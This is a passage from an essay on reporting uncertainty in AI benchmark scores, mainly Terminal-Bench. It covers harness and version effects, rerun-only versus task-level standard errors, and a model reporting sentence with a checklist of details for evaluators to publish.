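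Some harness effects also have a simple cause. *Benchmarks as Software*, a study of the corrected version 2.1, found that switching OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Raising the time limit for each task closed the gap, so the drop came mostly from models running out of time. An evaluator can fix that by setting a suitable limit, without modelling a population of harnesses.

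The estimate of 3.5 points may itself be too low for comparisons on the public leaderboard. If it were the only source of variation, one model's scores should typically span about 7 points across four harnesses and 4 points across two. *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings* reports these spans:

| Model | Harnesses | Span (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 15 |
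| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 |

Two of the spans are far larger than expected. Messing estimated the interaction from results with matching settings, while public entries may differ in other ways besides the harness. Some harnesses may also be better for every model, which would widen the spans without affecting comparisons within one harness.

Li and Ni's test, from the section on configurations, applies here. Terminal-Bench results are usually reported with the harness named, so the standard error for a claim that one model beats another *with the Terminus 2 harness* should allow for new tasks but not for new harnesses. If the claim is that the model is better at command-line work in general, the standard error should allow for both.

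### The case for fixed tasks

A rerun-only interval is appropriate when the tasks stay the same. For example, leaderboard organizers may rerun an agent to check that a submitted score is genuine, or a developer may want to know whether a software update has broken something that used to work. Adding variation from hypothetical new tasks could hide a real change in these cases.

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes 89 curated tasks, each with its own environment, human-written solution and tests. The earlier objection to imagined populations of items applies here too. A rerun-only interval doesn't require defining a larger population of such tasks.

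Most readers have other tasks in mind, though. Messing sensibly advises them to treat rerun-only intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

The task list has also changed. An audit in *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. After the repairs in version 2.1, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, although the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). A 12-point rise is about seven to eleven times the rerun-only standard error in the table above. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed another eight tasks and fixed 19. Two of the eight had become too easy to distinguish between the latest models, and two had public solutions. A score therefore needs a version number, and its rerun-only interval applies only to that version.

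Even reruns on the same version may produce different scores if the computers differ. When Anthropic strictly enforced each task's resource limits, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts, compared with 0.5% with no limits. The public leaderboard uses a provider that enforces the limits less strictly, so a laboratory that enforces them strictly could get a lower score than the leaderboard with the same model and harness.

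### A model reporting sentence

A good report states what the score is, how the evaluator obtained it and what each error bar covers. Zhou and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 on LeetCode make a convenient example:

GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of 99 LeetCode problems, averaged over five runs with one prompt at temperature 0.3. The standard error was 4.6 points for new problems of the same kind and 1.0 point for reruns of these 99. Neither figure includes variation between prompts.

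This takes one sentence and supports two claims. It also keeps readers from mistaking the smaller figure for the larger one, or from assuming that either covers a change of prompt.

Benchmarks scored by a judge need another component in their standard error, for the choice of judge. In *L2-Bench*, a judge model checks answers to 1,000 language-teaching tasks against lists of pass-or-fail criteria, and Claude Opus 4.7 has the top score of 85.5%. The standard error for that score could be split into parts for the choice of tasks, reruns and the choice of judge. The part for tasks should be about a point or less if task scores stay between 0 and 1. If the score varied across judges with a standard deviation of 2 points, the choice of judge would be the largest source of error.

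Tasks that test the same teaching skill share some criteria, so one strict or badly worded criterion could affect many of them at once. Clustering the tasks by skill would account for this in the task part of the standard error.

Along with the sentence, evaluators should publish:

- the number of items, runs and configurations, and any clusters
- the method behind each error bar, and whether it shows a standard error or a 95% interval
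- the benchmark version, prompts, harness, judge, temperature, time limits and computing resources
- the score from every configuration they tried, and how much they tuned the prompt and on which items
- the result for every item in every run, which lm-eval saves by default and which lets readers calculate paired or clustered standard errors themselves
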